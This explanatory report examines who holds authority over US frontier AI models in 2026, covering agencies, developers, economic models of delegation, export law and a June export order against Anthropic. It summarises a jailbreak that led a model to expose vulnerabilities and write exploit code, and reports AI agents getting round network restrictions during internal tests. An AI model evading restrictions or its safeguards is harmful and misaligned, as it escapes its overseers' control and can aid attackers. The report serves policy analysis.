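# Who decides about frontier AI: dividing authority between US national security agencies and industry

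## The decisions, the agencies and the companies

A frontier model is an AI model that is among the most generally capable of its time. In the United States, a few private companies build these models and decide who may use them. The federal government holds classified intelligence about foreign adversaries, controls exports and is responsible for the country's defence. During 2026 the companies and the government clashed repeatedly over who decides what happens to these models. In June the Commerce Department issued an order that led one developer to take two of its models offline worldwide.

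The officials with the right to decide about frontier AI answer to an elected president and to Congress, but they often lack the necessary knowledge. Most of what they learn about an unreleased model depends on the cooperation of the company that trained it. The company's engineers know the model far better, but they have no public mandate, and their employer earns money by launching quickly. Intelligence agencies, however, know things about adversaries that no developer can find out for itself. After the June clash, Axios' *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle* (2026) concluded that neither companies nor governments were likely to accept the other as sole authority.

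### Why frontier models are dual-use

The word "frontier" has no fixed technical definition. An article in Just Security calls the phrase tech jargon with a "sketchy origin story", and any list of frontier models goes out of date within months. Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed in June 2026, uses the narrower category of covered frontier models, whose cyber capabilities meet a classified threshold.

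Export law applies the term "dual-use" to goods and technology with both civilian and military applications, such as sensors, lasers and avionics. Governments coordinate their controls on these items through the Wassenaar Arrangement, an agreement among exporting states. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the June order treats advanced AI systems as potential dual-use tools that the government would like to see early.

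Computer security shows why the comparison holds, because defenders and attackers have to find the same flaws, whether to repair them or to use them. In April 2026 the developer Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that it said could identify and exploit "zero-day" vulnerabilities, flaws that the software's makers have not yet discovered or patched. According to Just Security's *The Governance Gap Mythos Exposed*, the company withheld the model from the public, gave it to a small group of critical-infrastructure providers and committed $100 million to help them fix their systems. Anthropic had an interest in the claim about its model's strength, but companies with early access gave similar warnings, and David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser who dismisses most talk of AI danger, conceded that these cyber risks were "more on the real side".

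Biology raises the same problem. In *The Next Mythos Moments*, Leicht and Phillips-Robins (2026) expect that models trained for biological research will also help criminals and hostile states design weapons, much as strong hacking ability emerged in models trained for software engineering. If that is right, developers cannot easily build the useful capability without the dangerous one. Defenders can patch software within weeks of a warning, but they need far longer to prepare vaccines, stockpiles and pathogen surveillance.

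### Seven decisions

Governing frontier AI involves about seven decisions over the life of a single model, and at the end of 2026 no single body made all of them. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* makes a similar point about the word "nationalization", which it would divide into questions of custody, release authority, access controls and ultimate decision rights.

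1. Whether to train the model. The developer decides alone. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 2023 obliged companies to report their largest training runs, but Trump rescinded it in January 2025 and Congress has passed nothing in its place.

2. Whether to use it inside the company. The developer decides this too, usually out of public view. Helen Toner, who heads Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and once sat on OpenAI's board, told Axios that unreleased models could still be misused by insiders or leak to adversaries. She would have assessors examine each company's most capable models every quarter, whether or not a launch is near.

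3. Whether to release it to the public. In law this remains the developer's choice. No regulator could have ordered Anthropic to hold Mythos Preview back, and none could have stopped a release. California's law on frontier developers, in force since January 2026, and New York's, which takes effect in January 2027, require disclosure but give regulators no power to halt a deployment. Order 14409 invites developers to a voluntary pre-release review, in which the government examines a model before partners or the public receive it.

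4. Whom to admit early. Anthropic chose the first users of Mythos Preview itself. By late June the choice had partly moved: Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) reports that OpenAI, under pressure from the administration, opened its GPT-5.6 models at first only to entities that the federal government had vetted. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* considers this list of approved organisations the least examined feature of the process and potentially the most consequential.

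5. Whether to sell abroad. The company finds the customers, and the Commerce Department can require a licence. The government also pushes in the other direction. A July 2025 order, which George Mason University's *Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack, Executive Order 14320* (2025) reproduces in part, set up a national effort to promote exports of American AI.

6. Whether to use it in war or intelligence. Military commanders and intelligence chiefs decide on operations, but they first have to obtain the model from its maker, on terms that both sides accept. The Department of Defense and Anthropic fell out over such terms in early 2026.

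7. Whether to withdraw it. A developer that runs a model on servers under its control can switch it off. In June 2026 the government brought about a withdrawal by means of export law: it required a licence before any foreign person could use two Anthropic models, and the company concluded that it could comply only by shutting out everyone. Where a developer has published a model's weights, the trained parameters that anyone can copy and run, nobody can withdraw it. The Chinese company DeepSeek released a model in this way in January 2025.

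The government has the most control when a model crosses a border or enters a government system, and the least over training and internal use, which come first and which outsiders can hardly observe. It has intermediate control over release and early access, which were the subject of most of the disputes in 2026. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence institute RUSI, describes the question of access as moving quietly from open politics into national security.

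### The government bodies

Several departments can claim authority over these decisions, mostly under powers that Congress created for other purposes. The Department of Defense has also used the name Department of War since September 2025.

| Body | Mission | Powers that bear on frontier models |
|---|---|---|
| National Security Agency (NSA) | Signals intelligence and cybersecurity, within the Department of Defense | Its director determines which models count as covered frontier models |
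| Director of National Intelligence | Heads the US intelligence agencies and advises the president | Coordinates those agencies; has no licensing power over developers |
| Department of Defense | Runs the armed forces | Buys models, negotiates the terms of use and can bar a supplier from its contracts |
| Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) | Administers export controls on dual-use goods and technology, within the Commerce Department | Can require a licence before foreigners receive controlled technology |
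| CAISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation | Evaluates AI models, within the Commerce Department | Tests what developers agree to share; cannot block a release |
| Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) | Protects civilian federal networks and helps operators of critical infrastructure | Issues binding directives to civilian agencies, but not to developers |
| Energy Department's nuclear laboratories | Design and maintain nuclear weapons | Supply classified scientific expertise; have no say over release |
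| White House offices | Advise the president and coordinate departments | Shape policy through the chief of staff, the national security adviser, the National Cyber Director and the science office |

The formal organisation chart does not reliably show who has led AI policy. Sacks left the White House in March 2026, and according to ABC Color's *EE.UU. acuerda con Google, Microsoft y xAI revisar sus modelos de IA* (2026), the chief of staff, Susie Wiles, and the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, then took leading roles. Treasury is neither an intelligence agency nor a technical one, but when Amazon wanted to warn the administration about a weakness in an Anthropic model that June, it went to Bessent, who already knew the Mythos programme because large banks planned to use it. Axios cites the episode as evidence that the administration made such decisions through improvised channels.

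The lead shifted again in October, when Trump put Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, in charge of a new Super Intelligence Force. The force reports to the president and Wiles, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). Clayton had been a corporate lawyer, chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission and a federal prosecutor. Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?* notes that he is not an AI researcher.

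Of the government bodies, CAISI has the most direct experience of the models. It began under Biden as the AI Safety Institute. The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in 2025, then the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) in autumn 2026. By May 2026 its staff had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models the public had never seen. Developers frequently give it versions with the safeguards reduced or removed, according to *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, from its parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Leicht and Phillips-Robins call it the government's deepest repository of AI expertise.

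CAISI's standing does not match that description. It receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. In November 2026 it had no permanent leader, and ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026) cited two former officials who said the White House had asked CAISI staff to report there informally. Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), gives the lead on pre-release review to Treasury, Defense (through the NSA) and Homeland Security (through CISA). Commerce, acting through NIST, is only one of those they must consult. So the government itself also has a mismatch between who has the right to decide and who has the knowledge to decide well.

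Third Way's *Check Before Launch* describes CAISI, the evaluator, and BIS, which can restrict exports, as a natural fit because they are in the same department. Currently, though, CAISI has no power to stop a model it tests, and BIS can block a sale without any testing.

### The developers

Anthropic makes the Claude models, including Mythos and Fable, and has been both a supplier to the government and its main opponent. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in June 2026 for mandatory testing and for giving the government the power to block dangerous releases, days before the Commerce Department acted against Anthropic. OpenAI, under Sam Altman, makes ChatGPT and the GPT models. Both companies have let government evaluators test models before release since 2024, as the James Madison Institute notes. Google DeepMind, which makes Gemini, signed a testing agreement with CAISI in May 2026,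 as did Microsoft and Elon Musk's AI company, xAI. By the end of the year, xAI was dealing with the White House under the name SpaceX.

Meta also develops frontier models. Nvidia matters chiefly because it makes the chips the others train on, and its foreign sales show how much discretion the Commerce Department has. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that licensing records showed that by 11 May 2026 the department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, although none had shipped.

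Anthropic, OpenAI and the administration are all parties to the disputes of 2026, and each has reasons to describe them in its own favour.

### Timeline, 2023 to 2026

- July 2023: Leading AI companies make voluntary safety commitments to the Biden administration.
- 30 October 2023: Biden signs Executive Order 14110. Trump rescinds it on 20 January 2025.
- 2024: Anthropic and OpenAI agree to give the Commerce Department's evaluators access to new models before release.
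- Early 2026: The Department of Defense and Anthropic clash over the military use of Anthropic's models.
- April 2026: Anthropic announces Mythos Preview and withholds it from the public.
- 2 June 2026: Trump signs Executive Order 14409, which sets up voluntary pre-release review.
- 12 to 30 June 2026: A Commerce Department export order leads Anthropic to take Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline. Public access to Fable 5 returns after 18 days, as Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, recounts. On 26 June OpenAI confirms the limits on GPT-5.6.
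- August 2026: The White House completes its framework for voluntary review. It had still not published the text on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, or by 13 October, when Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, asked which models it covers.
- 29 September to 4 October 2026: Six companies sign a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight, the subject of Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Trump then announces the Super Intelligence Force.
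- November to December 2026: Democrats win majorities in both houses of Congress. On 3 December the accord's signatories agree to hire external auditors by the end of the year, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*.

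## Formal authority and real authority

People use the word "control" for four different things when they discuss frontier AI. The right to decide comes from law, a contract or ownership. Practical control is the ability to bring about an outcome or prevent it. Expertise is the knowledge needed to make a good decision, and responsibility is the duty to answer for the result. A ship's captain has all four, but with a frontier model, different parties hold them. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) observes that companies can build, evaluators can check and warn, and governments can regulate within their borders, but that no structure connects these abilities.

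A government can also have legal authority and not use it. In January 2025, the Biden administration put export controls on the weights of certain advanced models. The Trump administration declined to enforce the rule and moved to rescind it, though it kept controls on advanced chips (Chesterman 2026, *Architecture Without an Architect?*). Chesterman concludes that states still have formidable powers, but that these no longer correspond to the points at which firms decide what to build and when to release it.

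### How a right to decide can become empty

The standard account of formal and real authority comes from economics. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) defines formal authority as the right to decide and real authority as effective control over decisions. For example, shareholders have formal authority over the board of directors, but top executives may dominate the board, and those executives often approve whatever their divisions propose.

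In their model a principal, such as a chief executive, hires an agent to find and recommend a project. Each can put effort into learning what the possible projects would bring, and each learns either everything or nothing. If the principal knows the facts, she picks her own favourite and ignores the recommendation. If only the agent knows them, she approves his proposal, because his favourite is usually tolerable for her and a blind choice could be disastrous. Suppose, with invented figures, that she informs herself in 20% of cases and he does so in 60%. She has formal authority in every case, but she makes the decision herself in only 20% and approves his choice in 48% (0.8 × 0.6). In the other 32% neither knows enough and no project goes ahead.

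If the principal gives the subordinate the formal right to decide, he works harder at finding things out, since nobody can overrule him, but she loses control over what he chooses. Even if she keeps the right, he gains real authority when she has too many matters to oversee or too little time. In a version of the model about urgent decisions, the principal checks less the sooner a product will become obsolete, which is discouraging for anyone who has to review AI models that developers replace within months. Executive Order 14409 puts three departments in the lead, and splitting oversight among several superiors may raise the chance that one of them says no, or it may let the subordinate play them off against each other.

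Formal authority can also reduce the information its holder receives. Aghion and Tirole find that when a principal and an agent want different things, an agent whom the principal can overrule has reason to tell her less, because a well-informed principal is more likely to overrule him. If CAISI could block releases, developers might show it fewer unreleased models, unless the law also compelled them to share. In Aghion and Tirole's model, however, an agent who trusts the principal's aims may communicate more as her subordinate than he would if he were independent.

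Aghion and Tirole's model fits frontier AI imperfectly, because the principal in it can always reverse a decision, and the US government has no such right for most releases. With GPT-5.6, OpenAI had the formal right to choose its first customers, but the administration had much of the real authority, which reversed the usual mismatch. A count of overruled decisions would miss this case, since people drop proposals that they expect to fail. Aghion and Tirole suggest also looking at whom people court. By that measure, Treasury Secretary Bessent had considerable real authority when Amazon took him its warning about an Anthropic model.

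Developers can lose real authority over their own systems too. Rosenbacke and colleagues describe how AI agents, programs that carry out tasks without step-by-step instruction, got round network restrictions during OpenAI's internal tests in 2026. Engineers saw some of the unauthorised traffic in May but did not understand its wider significance until an audit in July, so for two months OpenAI had formal authority to stop the agents but did not know it needed to.

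### Five shares in a decision

Between deciding alone and having no say lie several intermediate positions, which differ most in what happens when the holder does nothing.

| Share | What the holder can do | If the holder stays silent | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Command | Order others to act | Others carry on as before | CISA's binding directives to civilian agencies |
| Veto | Stop what another party has decided | The decision goes ahead | The power to block dangerous releases that Dario Amodei proposed in June 2026 |
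| Consent | Agree or refuse before anything happens | Nothing happens | A BIS export licence; a contract between the Department of Defense and a developer |
| Consultation | Give a view that the decider must hear but may reject | The decider goes ahead without it | The Commerce Department's place, through NIST, in Order 14409 |
| Information | Learn what another party is doing | No effect | Disclosure under California's law on frontier developers |

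A veto and a consent requirement give an agency similar formal authority, but they work differently when the agency is short of staff. Models it has no time to review go ahead if it has only a veto, but are held up if the developer needs its consent.

Aghion and Tirole also describe contingent delegation, in which the agent may start a project without permission and the principal can stop it later. Stopping it has a high cost, so the principal intervenes only when the harm looks large. The withdrawal of Fable 5 resembled this, since the government stepped in only after Anthropic had released the model. The arrangement gives the government no control over a model once its developer has published the weights.

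### When to leave the decision to a biased expert

A government that knows less than a company could ask for advice and then decide, or it could let the company decide. The choice depends on how far their interests diverge. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) showed that a biased expert reports only a range in which the truth lies, and that the range gets wider as the expert's interests diverge from the decision-maker's.

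*Lecture 4* (Wolitzky, 2024) sets out a standard version of their model that can be used to quantify the choice. Let the right breadth of a release be a point between 0 (nobody outside the company) and 1 (everyone), with every value equally likely. The company knows the right breadth, but the government does not. The government's loss is the square of the distance between the breadth chosen and the right one. The company always wants a release wider than the right breadth by a fixed amount, called its bias.

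If the company's bias is 0.1 and the government delegates, the company overshoots by 0.1 and the loss is 0.1², or 0.010. If the government asks for advice, it cannot rely on an exact figure, because a company that expected to be believed would add 0.1. It can rely on a rough answer, "narrow" or "broad", with the dividing line at 0.3. The government then picks the middle of that range, which is 0.15 for "narrow" and 0.65 for "broad". A company whose true value is 0.3 would like 0.4, which is equally far from both, so it has no preference between them. With a lower true value it prefers the narrow release, and with a higher one the broad release, so it gains nothing by lying. The average loss is (0.3³ + 0.7³)/12, or about 0.031, roughly three times the loss from letting the company choose.

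With a bias of 0.3, no advice from the company is credible. The loss from delegation is now 0.3², or 0.090. The government does slightly better by always picking the midpoint, which gives a loss of 1/12, or about 0.083. The two losses are equal at a bias of about 0.29.

Dessein (2002), in *Authority and Communication in Organizations*, established the general rule that a principal should delegate to a better-informed agent unless their conflict of interest is large relative to the principal's uncertainty. He also found that keeping a veto usually leaves the principal worse off, except where the conflict is extreme, and that handing control to an intermediary is sometimes best. The veto finding goes against the common intuition in AI policy that a government loses nothing by keeping a veto.

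However, nobody can directly measure the bias of Anthropic or OpenAI, and a squared loss may badly understate the harm of a catastrophe. The advantage of delegation also depends on having many degrees of release to choose from. If the only choice is yes or no and the government always follows the company's recommendation, advice and delegation lead to the same releases.

### When both sides hold secrets

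In Crawford and Sobel's model, the receiver has no information that the sender lacks. A decision to release an AI model is different, because the company has tested the model and an intelligence agency may know what adversaries plan to do with such a tool. Deimen (2023) found that when information is dispersed in this way within an organisation, the better-informed division should sometimes decide even if the other has more at stake. This finding offers little guidance when each side is better informed about a different half of the problem.

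In an invented example, a model may have a dangerous capability that would do harm of 20 if an adversary used it. A delay would do harm of 1 but give defenders enough time to prevent the larger harm. The company knows from its tests whether the chance that the capability is real is 0.9 or 0.05. The agency knows from its sources whether the chance that an adversary would use it is 0.5 or 0.02. All four combinations are equally likely, and for now both parties want only what is best for the public.

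| Capability real (company knows) | Adversary uses it (agency knows) | Expected damage if released | Best choice | Company alone | Agency alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 9.00 | Delay | Delay | Delay |
| 0.9 | 0.02 | 0.36 | Release | Delay | Release |
| 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.50 | Release | Release | Delay |
| 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.02 | Release | Release | Release |

Only the first combination justifies a delay. But a company that finds a strong capability has to guess whether adversaries would misuse it. It uses the average chance, 0.26, calculates an expected damage of 4.68 and holds the model back whether or not anyone would have misused it. The agency makes the same kind of mistake with a model that probably cannot do what the agency fears. Each party, deciding alone, therefore stops one harmless model as well as the dangerous one. The average loss is 0.63 if the company decides, about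 0.60 if the agency does and 0.47 if they pool what they know.

If the agency and the company could each stop a release, the result would be worse than if either decided alone, because between them they would stop both harmless models, for an average loss of about 0.76. They get the best result, an average loss of 0.47, if each says only "high" or "low" and they delay the release when both say "high". This doesn't require the agency to reveal a source or the company to hand over its weights.

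That works only if both are honest. Suppose the company would bear a tenth of any damage but all of the loss from a delay. In the dangerous case, it then expects to lose 0.9 from releasing the model and 1 from waiting. It would want to release even with full information, and it would say "low" to be allowed to. An agency that takes the blame for attacks but loses nothing from delays would be tempted to overstate the danger. The two parties therefore have to give each other what Aghion and Tirole call hard information, which the recipient can verify, and verifying a claim about a model's abilities takes skilled testing.

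### Who ought to decide

Wang (2026), in *Final Authority in AI Governance*, warns of "authority without consequence", where a developer knows its model best but does not bear the full results of each use. Wang would keep strong upstream powers over dangerous capabilities but leave the final say over a particular business use to the organisation that carries it out and answers for it. A hospital that deploys a model can take that role. A public release has no such organisation, because the consequences would fall on millions of people who depend on vulnerable software, and they cannot all take part in the decision.

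The legal philosopher Joseph Raz argued in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986) that an authority is legitimate if people would act better on the reasons they already have by following its instructions than by relying on their own judgement. Its instructions then replace their own weighing of those reasons, whereas advice would only add to it. Suppose an agency tells Anthropic to hold a model back for a month. Anthropic already has reasons not to help criminals and reasons to get a useful product to its customers. In the invented example, a body that had heard from both sides would pass Raz's test easily, since obeying it would cut the average loss from 0.63 to 0.47. An agency that had never seen the company's results would only just pass, and a small change in the figures would make it fail. On Raz's view, then, the government's claim to obedience depends partly on how much it knows about the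 models.

Better judgement does not obviously give anyone a right to rule. If OpenAI's engineers understood Anthropic's models better than Anthropic did, OpenAI would still have no right to order Anthropic to withhold one. Raz has a partial reply. He thought an authority also needs the actual power to settle matters, and a competitor's orders would hardly help Anthropic act on its own reasons. But this does not explain why voters should have a say even when they judge worse than the experts.

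The political scientist Peter Feaver takes up that point in *Armed Servants* (2003), his study of civilian control over the US military. He argues that elected civilians have a "right to be wrong". Soldiers can estimate a risk, but only civilians may decide how much risk the country should accept, even if they decide badly. By the same argument, officials would have the right to make the mistake of delaying a release, at a loss of 1, when engineers correctly put the model's expected damage at 0.36. They could also accept a danger that the company would rather avoid.

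One objection is that soldiers serve the state and swear to obey lawful orders, while a software company only has to obey the law. Congress has not given officials a general power to halt releases, so they cannot claim a right to be wrong in using one. Feaver's argument therefore supports an act of Congress, even an unwise one, better than it supports informal pressure from the White House.

It also relies on voters being able to see and punish mistakes. Because the threshold in Order 14409 is classified, voters cannot tell whether the director of the NSA has chosen the wrong models. Rosenbacke and colleagues distinguish answerability, the duty to explain a decision, from accountability, which requires that the explanation can lead to correction or sanction. Officials could explain such a decision to members of Congress in private, but the public could not judge whether anyone should lose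 office over it.

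## What the government can legally order, and the export order of June 2026

Congress has given officials no general power to halt the release of an AI model. An administration that wants to stop a release has to use a law written for another purpose, such as keeping sensitive technology from foreign armies or supplying the US military. The main options are the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the Defense Production Act of 1950 and the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977.

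The president cannot fill this gap with an executive order. As Tech Policy Press explains, an order can create duties, penalties or licences for private companies only when it enforces powers that a statute already grants. The Supreme Court applied this limit in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952), when it held that President Truman could not seize the country's steel mills without authority from Congress or the Constitution. Executive Order 14409 stays within the limit because its pre-release review is voluntary. But ten days after Trump signed it, the Commerce Department used the 2018 act to require a licence for two Anthropic models.

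### Export control law

BIS applies the 2018 act through the Export Administration Regulations, which cover goods, software and technology. "Technology" here means only information required to develop, produce or use some other item, such as the process for making a sensor. BIS normally puts an item on a control list, and exporters look up whether they need a licence to send it to a given country. They may need one even if nothing leaves the United States. If an American company shows controlled technology or source code to a foreign national at its own offices, the law treats this as an export to that person's home country, known as a "deemed export". This rule does not apply to lawful permanent residents.

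BIS can also act against a single company by sending it an "is informed" letter, a confidential notice that the company now needs a licence for certain transactions. The requirement takes effect immediately, without public notice or comment. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026), the Commerce Department has sent such letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chip-making equipment to particular Chinese customers, and a public rule often follows.

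The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 controlled model weights through an entry on the control list. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule, so officials who wanted to restrict a model a year later had no working list entry to apply.

The regulations exclude software and technology that are already published. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, an essay on the June order, presents this as a plausible defence for Anthropic because its model was so widely available. But customers could only send questions to Fable 5, which stayed on Anthropic's servers, so it is hard to argue that Anthropic had published it. A developer that posts its weights for anyone to download has a much stronger claim. Export law is therefore easier to use against a model that its developer can still shut off than against one whose weights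 are already public and can't be recalled.

Companies have few ways to contest a BIS decision in court. The 2018 act exempts the department's export decisions from most of the Administrative Procedure Act, including the provisions that normally let a judge set aside an agency decision as arbitrary. A challenger can still argue that the department exceeded the statute or breached the Constitution. But ignoring an order while waiting for a ruling is risky, because a wilful violation can bring up to 20 years in prison.

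### Is using a hosted model an export?

Most customers use frontier models by sending requests over the internet to servers that the developer controls, which send back answers. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) distinguishes three things that BIS might try to control, each of which raises a different legal difficulty.

| What BIS might control | Who would be affected | Main legal difficulty |
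|---|---|---|
| The weights | Foreign employees who can reach them, and anyone abroad who receives a copy | Customers never receive the weights, so this would not restrict ordinary use |
| Dangerous outputs | Foreign users whose answers would help them develop or use controlled items, such as tools for cyberattacks | The outputs do not exist until someone asks for them, and the June letter did not mention them |
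| Access to the running model | Every foreign user | BIS has long treated remote use of software as outside export law |

The June order depended on the control of access, but three BIS advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, support a narrower reading of what counts as an export. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that industry has relied on them for the view that remote use is not an export if the customer receives no technology or source code. The opinions were still on the bureau's website when the order was issued. In a 2016 rule, BIS also explained that potential access to technology is not a "release", because it does not reveal the technology itself.

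On 12 January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would let BIS regulate remote access to controlled items. The bill then went to a Senate committee, according to Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026). A bill that only one chamber has passed is weak evidence of what existing law means, but the House evidently saw a gap in the law, which makes it awkward for the department to claim that it already has this power.

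The best argument for the department is distillation. A foreign laboratory can send a model huge numbers of questions and train its own model on the answers, and so acquire some of the technology without seeing the weights. Anthropic itself has accused Chinese laboratories of doing this. Harvard Law Review compares distillation with the reverse engineering of object code, the version of a program that a computer runs. A skilled engineer can laboriously recover source code from object code, yet the regulations do not treat releasing object code to a foreigner in the United States as a deemed export. Distillation also takes many queries, so it would justify limits on bulk use better than a ban on every foreign user.

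Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI told Fortune that the letter was on "very shaky legal ground", partly because courts have treated published computer code as protected speech. Rozenshtein, writing before the text of the letter became public, called the legal framework "facially plausible". Both thought the legal case was weakest on whether remote use is an export, which they considered far from clear. A control on the weights would have been much easier to defend, but ordinary customers would have kept their access to Fable 5.

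### The Defense Production Act and emergency powers

Congress passed the Defense Production Act during the Korean War to get industry to supply what the military needed. A month before the June order, Ball and Frazier (2026), in *Kicking the Tires*, examined whether the act or any other existing statute would let the president make developers submit models for vetting. Title I of the act lets him require companies to accept and prioritise defence contracts. Title III lets him encourage production with grants and loan guarantees. Title VII includes a power to collect information from companies by taking testimony or inspecting their books, records and property.

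The government might use Title I to obtain a model for a military purpose ahead of other customers, and Title VII to get the results of a developer's own tests. Biden based the testing requirements in his 2023 order on the act, but Ball and Frazier find no clear basis in it for compelled vetting. Congress meant the information power mainly for finding weak points in defence supply chains, and a model for the general public may have little direct connection with any defence programme. Tech Policy Press assumes the president could invoke the act to force companies into pre-release review. Even then, the power to inspect a model would not automatically include the power to forbid its release.

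The International Emergency Economic Powers Act is the basis of most US sanctions. Once the president has declared a national emergency over a foreign threat, the Treasury can block or regulate dealings in which a foreign country or national has an interest. The act suits hosted models better than export law does in one respect, because the Treasury does not have to show that anyone has "released" a technology. Sanctions on Russia already cover some cloud-based services. The strongest objection is the Berman Amendment, which bars using the act to restrict "informational materials", a term that arguably covers a model and its answers. Harvard Law Review adds that the existing emergency order on information technology was designed for imports, and that the Treasury has no equivalent of the "is informed" letter.

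Export law and the emergency act both require a foreign connection, so neither gives officials an obvious way to stop a release confined to Americans, even if the person most likely to misuse the model is an American criminal. The June order cut off American users only as a side effect.

### The order of 12 June

Relations between Anthropic and the security agencies were already poor, partly because of Project Glasswing, the company's early-access programme for Mythos models. The administration had approved 111 organisations for the programme, many of them overseas, and Anthropic then told officials that it had added about 50 more. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) summarises Washington Post reporting that the additions included a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of links to China. A source close to Anthropic said that the company quickly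 cut off a telecommunications firm when the government asked. The Post also reported that the NSA was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. If so, the flaw that Amazon reported may have prompted the order without being its main cause.

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June. Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, went only to a small group of Glasswing partners. A source close to the company told Axios that Anthropic had notified the government several times and that nobody had objected. Administration officials gave a different account of the preparations. Sources told FOX Business that the government had described the release as the first test case for Order 14409 (*Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, 2026).

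Amazon's researchers soon found a "jailbreak", a way of getting past a model's safeguards. It led Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Amazon told Anthropic about the finding. On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it to White House officials on a call about something else, and they referred him to Treasury Secretary Bessent. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that at least five other companies also contacted senior officials. The White House asked the NSA to help review the problem, and the agency replied that users could remove the safeguards, according to a WIRED report, *Anthropic Is Still at Odds With the White House* (2026).

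Accounts of the next day differ. An administration official told Axios that colleagues spent hours early on 12 June trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said the government called at 1 p.m. and gave it 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a "national security threat" without giving details. David Sacks wrote that the administration had asked Dario Amodei to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and that he refused. A source close to the company told FOX Business that it never refused to fix anything. A company that thought the flaw trivial could have offered to discuss it while keeping the product on sale, and officials in a hurry could have taken that as a refusal.

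Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. It required Anthropic to get a licence before providing either model to anyone abroad or to any foreign national anywhere, including its own foreign employees in the United States. Lutnick threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" for violations. Reuters, which saw a copy of the letter, reported in *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) that he feared military intelligence in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models. He did not explain which intelligence uses the models would make possible.

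Lutnick relied on two powers. A BIS regulation, section 744.22, lets the bureau require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in certain countries. Section 4817 of the export statute allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. An export control expert cited by Reuters said the department had never used this second power before. Mayer Brown considers that the models' reported hacking ability gave the risk finding some factual basis, but that a worldwide licence requirement on this ground has no precedent.

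Four members of the House, two from each party, asked in a letter of 18 June whether the department had followed the interagency and public notice process that section 4817 sets out for identifying an emerging technology (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). If it had not, they asked why it thought it could bypass that process.

Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, and by about 10 p.m. it had shut out all users. The company said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it would comply, but it disagreed that a narrow jailbreak justified recalling a product "deployed to hundreds of millions of people". It repeated its view that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a transparent, fair statutory process based on technical facts.

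### Who judged the flaw

The law required an official finding of unacceptable risk, and Lutnick signed it. Whether he was right depended on how easily users could get past the safeguards, what they gained by doing so, and whether a foreign intelligence service would take advantage, and no single body could judge all three.

Anthropic and the NSA mostly agreed on whether users could bypass the safeguards. The company had said at launch that probably no developer could prevent every jailbreak. It denied only that anyone had found a universal one, meaning a method that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities. Some press accounts said officials demanded that Anthropic make Fable 5 impossible to jailbreak. Such a demand would have kept the model offline indefinitely.

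They disagreed much more about what the bypass gave an attacker. Administration officials told FOX Business that it gave access to the full cyber abilities of the more advanced model, and Sacks spoke of a cyber weapon. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic reported that several less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, found the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested, even its small Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the single demonstration of an attack. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security, read the Amazon report and told Axios that the researchers had asked the kind of questions ordinary defenders ask. More than 80 security executives and experts signed an open letter supporting Anthropic's position.

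Anthropic's account is the better documented of the two, and other researchers can check it by repeating the tests on the models it named. But Anthropic chose the tests, had a large commercial interest in the result, and showed Moussouris the report. The NSA may also have worried less about what Amazon's researchers had obtained than about what a skilled attacker could obtain by developing their method further. The NSA has not published its reasoning, so outsiders cannot tell whether it tested that possibility.

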